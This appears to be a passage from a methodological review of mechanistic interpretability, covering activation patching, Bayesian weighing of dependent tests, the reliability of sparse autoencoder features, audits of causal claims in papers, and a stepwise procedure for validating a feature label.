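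Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. A percentage drop in preference can exaggerate an effect. For example, if only two names are possible and the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues argued in their original paper that several components often share such a task, so moving the preference almost halfway with one of them is substantial. The −8% from patching all the layer's neurons seems more informative than either figure for deciding whether the layer normally does this job.

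A second experiment used facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and each direction was trained on a single pair of them. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may just force one answer and fail on every other pair.

### Comparing a direction with the whole state

Christopher Potts, a co-author of the reply, later worked on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), which treats hidden pathways as a real risk. Grant and colleagues built a small network that recognises class A when the sum of three units is above zero. On real class A inputs, only the first two units ever fire. When they added the average difference between the classes to one class B input, the score was 0.5, which a real class A input can also produce, but all of it came from the third unit. From the output alone, the edit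 would seem to have reproduced the network's normal way of recognising class A. Grant and colleagues stress that whether this matters depends on the claim. The edit changes the class, but it doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend reporting a learned direction's effect beside the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on from there. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a film review, and they measured each effect as a fraction of the change from swapping the entire review. At the verb in a middle layer, copying the whole state had an effect of 0.09, while a learned direction had an effect of 0.86. Most of the learned direction's effect disappeared when they held the later attention patterns fixed.

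Across six small models, learned directions had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. The effects of separate parts of a state approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the whole's only if the rest has an opposite effect. The usual training goal rewards larger effects, so it favours such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole state's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

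This comparison flags the suspicious direction in GPT-2, where the two figures are 46.7% and −8%. It also flags the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful, because its 140.7% exceeds the 123.6% from copying the whole running summary at that token. It flags nothing in the toy network, because the halfway direction and the whole state both change the output by 4. To detect the unused pathway there, we have to look at neuron 2, which is active after the patch but never on a real input.

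## What agreement between methods assumes

Qwen's time head passed tests of necessity, readability and repair, but then failed to transfer an operation. A researcher who stopped after the first three tests might have been nearly certain of the head's role. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the confidence that three passes justify. That confidence depends heavily on whether the tests can give wrong results independently of each other.

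### Three passes

Suppose one proposed label in ten is right, so the odds in favour of a new one are 1 to 9. Each test of the label has a likelihood ratio:

ratio = (chance of a pass if the label is right) / (chance of a pass if the label is wrong)

If a test passes 60% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a label is right by 6, the ratio of the two rates. In this invented case, the ratio is 6 for reading fresh examples, 5 for ablation and 4 for steering.

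| Tests passed | Probability if the tests are independent | Probability if ablation and steering pass whenever reading does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% (1 to 9) | 10% (1 to 9) |
| Reading | 40% (6 to 9) | 40% (6 to 9) |
| Reading and ablation | 77% (30 to 9) | 40% (6 to 9) |
| Reading, ablation and steering | 93% (120 to 9) | 40% (6 to 9) |

"Independent" means that wrong labels that pass one test are no more likely than other wrong labels to pass the next, and that the same holds among right labels. Real tests usually fall between the two columns. Suppose 50% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones pass ablation overall, but 40% of the wrong ones that have already passed the reading test do. The ratio for ablation is then 50/40, or 1.25, and the probability rises from 40% to 45% instead of to 77%.

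The calculation should include failures too. With the 60% and 10% pass rates above, each failure multiplies the odds by 40/90, or about 0.44. Three passes on independent tests of this kind multiply the odds by 216. If the researcher also ran seven more such tests and all of them failed, the ten results together multiply the odds by 216 × (40/90)⁷, or about 0.74, which counts slightly against the label. A paper that reports only the three passes would make the evidence appear to favor the label.

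The ratio also depends on which rival explanation we compare against. Suppose "French text" and "accented letters" each start with a probability of 10%, and all other explanations share the remaining 80%. In the test texts, every French sentence has accents and no other sentence does. Three independent tests might together favour "French text" over the other explanations by 120 to 1, but they can't favour it over "accented letters". The probability of "French text" rises to 48%, and further tests on those texts can't raise it above 50%.

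The English sentence "The café is closed" can be a much better test. Suppose the feature is ten times as likely to be inactive on this sentence under the French label as under the accent label, and equally likely to be inactive under the French label and everything else. If the feature is inactive, the probability of "French text" rises to about 86%.

### What interpretability tests have in common

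Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for most of these tests, so the percentages are only illustrations. But it's easy to see where tests depend on one another, because they often share components.

| Shared ingredient | How one error can affect several tests | A way to reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | If an SAE merges two of the model's units, inspection, ablation and steering all describe the merged feature | Use a separately trained SAE, neurons or a supervised probe |
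| Texts | BERT's neuron 221 looked like a song detector for as long as the sentences came from Quora | Use other collections and controlled rewrites |
| Label | A vague label can seem to fit both the firing examples and the steered text | Write down what the label excludes |
| Proxy | Accepting hexadecimal as base64 distorts the measured specificity, sensitivity and correlation | Check a sample by hand |
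| Researcher | Cammarata alone sorted the curve patches, so his habits affected every figure that used them | Add a labeller who doesn't know the hypothesis |

A test that avoids some of these ingredients adds more evidence than another that shares them all. Liu and Deng predicted features' effects from weights alone, without texts or written labels. They chose features whose most strongly promoted tokens were closely related, such as spellings of the same word. Then they ablated 100 such features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on the text that activated it most. For comparison, they ablated features of the same size that fired at the same positions but promoted no coherent group of tokens. The chosen features had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

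The prediction and the ablation used the same feature direction from the same dictionary, so some of their agreement follows from the arithmetic. But the ablations show that later layers don't cancel the predicted effect, at least on the text that activates each feature most strongly.

### What causal claims from SAE features assume

The dictionary is the hardest ingredient to replace, because a claim about an SAE feature can't be stated without it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list four assumptions that such claims usually make:

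- Recoverability: the SAE finds the units that the model itself uses.
- Atomicity: its features don't break down into simpler ones.
- Monosemanticity: each feature corresponds to a single concept.
- Completeness: the SAE captures everything that matters causally.

Recoverability is the most important assumption, and a feature can pass every test in this report's opening example even when that assumption is false. Suppose a model stores "French" along the direction (1, 0) and "formal" along (0, 1), and later layers use the two separately. In the SAE's training text, French is nearly always formal, and a typical passage has activations of (3, 3). An SAE can reconstruct this with two features, as 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), for a total activation of 6, or with one feature, as 4.24 × (0.71, 0.71), for a total of 4.24. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the single feature.

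The resulting "formal French" feature fires on formal French. Ablating it makes formal French less likely, and steering with it makes formal French more likely. The three results agree with one another and with the label, even though the model has no "formal French" unit.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found signs of this merging in real SAEs. They trained a "meta-SAE", which decomposes the feature directions of another SAE. Many features of large SAEs were combinations of simpler, interpretable parts, and these parts resembled the features of smaller SAEs. Leask and colleagues attribute the combinations to the sparsity penalty.

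Smaller SAEs have the opposite problem of missing some features. When Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, some of those features added information that the smaller one lacked. Lin and Liu put the share of missing features at about a third. Neither size therefore gives a standard set of units, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

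Lin and Liu overstate the problem when they go further and argue that, without a standard set, an SAE's decomposition is arbitrary up to rotation. Rotating a set of sparse features usually makes them much less sparse, so the sparsity penalty rules out most rotations, even if it leaves several good dictionaries. The missing third is also stronger evidence against completeness than against recoverability, since a dictionary could lack many of the model's units and still be right about the ones it has.

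### Dictionaries with known answers and random parts

Researchers can test directly whether features are recoverable by building the activations themselves. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the exact number of features and the right level of sparsity.

When all the true features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active features per example instead of the number for each example, recovered 3 out of 3,200 but explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7–9%. Nearly all of those were the most common features. All four types explained about 71% of the variance,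 so explained variance could not be used to tell which SAE had recovered more of the true features.

TopK's success shows that the equal-frequency version of the problem was solvable. The percentages may not carry over to language models, whose features are unlikely to point in random directions. The experiment still shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a method has recovered the features.

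Comparisons with random baselines help estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a pass when the label or feature is wrong. If 85% of trained features and 80% of meaningless ones pass a test, the ratio is 1.06, so a pass provides almost no evidence. Korznikov and colleagues found something close to this when they trained partly random SAEs on real activations. These SAEs scored similarly to fully trained ones on descriptions and targeted edits, and almost as well on a test of how precisely individual features match given concepts (0.69 against 0.72).

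Those baselines were still partly meaningful, though. In the version that allowed some movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the directions had plenty of room to learn. The close scores show that these benchmarks aren't enough to validate a dictionary, but the baselines' scores probably overstate how often a truly random feature would pass.

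### Directions that match but never fire

Even if an SAE contains the right direction, the corresponding feature may not do what researchers expect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network to compress 32 known features into 8 numbers. The network represented 22 of the features and dropped the rest. Bal then trained SAEs on those 8 numbers and counted a feature as recovered if an SAE direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction.

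In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were causally inert. The SAE feature never fired when the true feature was present, so ablating it did nothing. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 were inert. Some of the inert matches had a similarity of almost exactly 1.

One cause is that the network often stores two features in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An SAE feature at (1, 0) matches both perfectly if we ignore the sign, but it fires only on the first. Steering the activations backwards along the same direction can still produce the second. In five such pairs, Bal found that steering had a strong and specific effect while ablation had none.

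Requiring the correct sign would exclude these matches. It wouldn't help with the other kind of failure Bal describes, in which the direction is right but the SAE's TopK rule keeps selecting other features. Bricken and colleagues avoided both problems when comparing their two models because they matched features by their activations.

A check on GPT-2 small gives only weak evidence of how common this is in real models. Of 83 concepts, 7 had a matching SAE feature, and 1 of those features was inert. A few directions were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so the closest feature can be a poor starting point for a label.

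### Different features from different runs

Retraining an SAE tests whether a feature depends on chance in training. Paulo and Belrose found that many features don't reappear when the random seed changes, but Barez and colleagues report that common, clear features reappear more often than rare ones.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. But reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the 500-million-token run, and scores for written descriptions didn't consistently improve with more data. So two SAEs can do about equally well on standard evaluations and still have mostly different features.

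Ghosh and colleagues prove that features from different runs will agree as the data grow if four conditions hold. The runs must have the same objective, their samples must represent the same data, training must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique except for how the features are numbered. The theorem doesn't prove the last condition, which is the doubtful one.

They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small groups of directions that do recur as groups. For example, two runs might choose different pairs of directions within the same plane. Claims about the plane, but not about either direction, would then still hold after retraining.

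A feature's recurrence across runs doesn't prove that it is recoverable either. The "formal French" feature could appear in every run because the same text and penalty would favour it.

### Audits of published papers

Papers seldom set out these assumptions. Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the conditions under which its evidence would establish its causal claims, though six discussed some of those conditions. Two people then coded 30 papers and also found no such section, but they had only titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year. Abstracts rarely show whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. The audit of ten papers is better evidence because it included searches of the main text, although it had a single coder and a hand-picked sample.

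Lin and Liu also counted papers that treat a successful measurement, such as an ablation effect, as if it settled the causal question. They found 19 or 26 out of 30, depending on how they resolved disagreements between coders. Agreement between the coders was moderate, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Their descriptions of individual papers contain mistakes. They write that Bricken and colleagues studied features in GPT-2, but Bricken and colleagues trained their own one-layer transformers. They write that Huang and colleagues ablated single neurons, but Huang and colleagues swapped activations between texts, in groups of up to a whole layer. They also record no falsifiability test for Bricken and colleagues, who compared their model with one that had shuffled weights. These mistakes don't change the count of zero, but they make the finer judgements harder to trust.

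Joshi and colleagues asked whether the wording of claims goes beyond the evidence. They separately graded the method and the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers, on a three-level scale of association, average effects and particular cases. The wording got a higher grade than the method in 53.5% of claims, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as claims of uniqueness.

Claude Opus 4.5 did the main grading, with human oversight. When seven language models repeated the grading separately, the share of claims they graded as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues point out that the models may have learned the same biases from the same literature, so even close agreement between them wouldn't show that the grades were right.

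The result also depends on how one reads "encodes". The grading guide puts the word at the highest level, so "the model encodes X" counts as a two-level overstatement if the evidence comes from a probe. But the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, the lowest level, which would make the same sentence accurate. They stress that the audit measures how readers could understand the wording and doesn't show that the findings are false.

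### Prediction and control without unique units

One could reply that a description is good if it lets people predict and control behaviour, whether or not its units are unique. Joshi and colleagues attribute a view of this kind to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who would judge interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. On this view, the "formal French" feature is good if it lets someone predict when the model will write formal French and prevent it, even if they don't know that the model stores formality and French separately.

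Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task supports a conclusion about another only if it rules out explanations that would hold for the first task but not the second. For example, a company that used the "formal French" feature to detect French might get excellent results on business letters and poor ones on text messages.

Testing the feature on text messages would reveal the problem without anyone having to settle what the model's real units are. So a pragmatist can recommend testing on the kind of text where the feature will be used. This isn't possible when nobody can collect that text in advance, for example when the concern is a rare failure in a situation that hasn't arisen yet. An accurate account of the mechanism would then be one of the few reasons to expect success on the tested text to carry over to the new situation.

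Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they suggest using them to generate difficult inputs before a model is released. If a description keeps predicting failures that nobody had seen, it is useful even to someone who doubts its units, and each correct prediction makes it harder to dismiss the description as a coincidence of the original texts.

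How much uniqueness a claim requires also depends on its purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, separating two classes requires the least, because a linear classifier works equally well after any reversible linear mixing of the features. Steering requires the right group of directions. Editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing others requires the individual units, so a dictionary that works for a classifier may not be good enough for an edit.

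### Graded claims and public review

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they want authors to list the assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail. Under Joshi and colleagues' checklist, authors would state the level of the evidence, the level of the claim, the alternatives that remain, and the models and tasks to which the result applies.

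These proposals catch different errors. Grading would flag the inference from "steering produces French" to "the model represents French". It wouldn't flag a modest claim about intervening on a badly chosen feature, but a list of assumptions about the dictionary might. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such lists could become boilerplate.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose that review continue in public after publication. They start from two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other on how a network performs a task. A third study found both partly right and traced the conflict to differences in method. Lan and colleagues suggest a website where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms too small for a paper, and where the community could revise its guidelines as evidence accumulates.

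The site would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the site would add a warning to every claim that relied on it. These records could also prevent some double counting, because a reader would see when an ablation and a steering result came from the same SAE.

Lan and colleagues also propose using probabilistic logic to turn the evidence into a score for people to check. Such a score could easily contain the same mistake, giving 93% where 40% is right. Recording dependencies helps, but someone still has to estimate how strong they are.

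The website is only a proposal, but Lan and colleagues did build a small tool that uses a language model to check a written explanation against ten guidelines. Their example met eight and failed two, because it didn't report results from several random starts or explore ties when removing components. The tool checks whether an explanation mentions the evidence, so it can't show whether the experiments were sound.

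### An order of work

Barez and colleagues recommend setting the scope, the criteria for success and the baselines before applying a method, and reporting unfavourable results with the rest. The steps below, in order, apply that advice to a claim about one feature.

1. **State the claim and its predictions.** For "French text", a researcher might predict that the feature fires on French but not on accented English, and that ablating it lowers the logits of French words by at least 0.5. The researcher should also write down which results would refute the label.

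2. **Fix the proxy.** The researcher chooses a language-detection program and its threshold before seeing any activations. Checking 200 of its decisions by hand gives a rough error rate.

3. **Sample the examples.** They should come from several collections and every level of activation, including zero. Half stay unread until the end.

4. **Intervene.** The researcher ablates the feature on every sampled text where it fires, and repeats the edit with control directions of the same size. Paraphrases show whether the effect depends on wording. Barez and colleagues measure this with 1 − (variance of the effects) / (mean squared effect). Effects of −2, −2 and −2 give 1, while −3, −3 and 0 give 0.67. The formula ignores whether the effects have the predicted sign, so that needs a separate count.

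5. **Read the disagreements.** Each text where the prediction failed gets an explanation, such as a proxy error, a miss or an unexpected effect. If reading them leads to a new label or proxy, the researcher tests it on the unread half, because it was designed to fit the first one.

6. **Seek counterexamples.** Someone who didn't propose the label tries to break it, with a fixed number of attempts. The same person should also try to break a well-supported label, which shows how often this kind of search succeeds against a good one. If the claim concerns the model's own units, this is also the time to repeat the work with a separately trained SAE.

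7. **Word the conclusion to fit.** Different results justify different sentences, as in these invented cases.

| Result | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on 90% of French texts and 3% of others | "Fires on most French text in these collections" | "Represents French" |
| Ablation lowers French logits on 85% of the texts where it fires | "Usually helps predict French words when active" | "Is necessary for writing French" |
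| Steering produces French on 70% of English prompts | "Can make the model write French at this strength" | "Is the model's French switch" |
| A close match appears in four of five new SAEs | "Usually recurs when we retrain this type of SAE" | "Is one of the model's basic units" |
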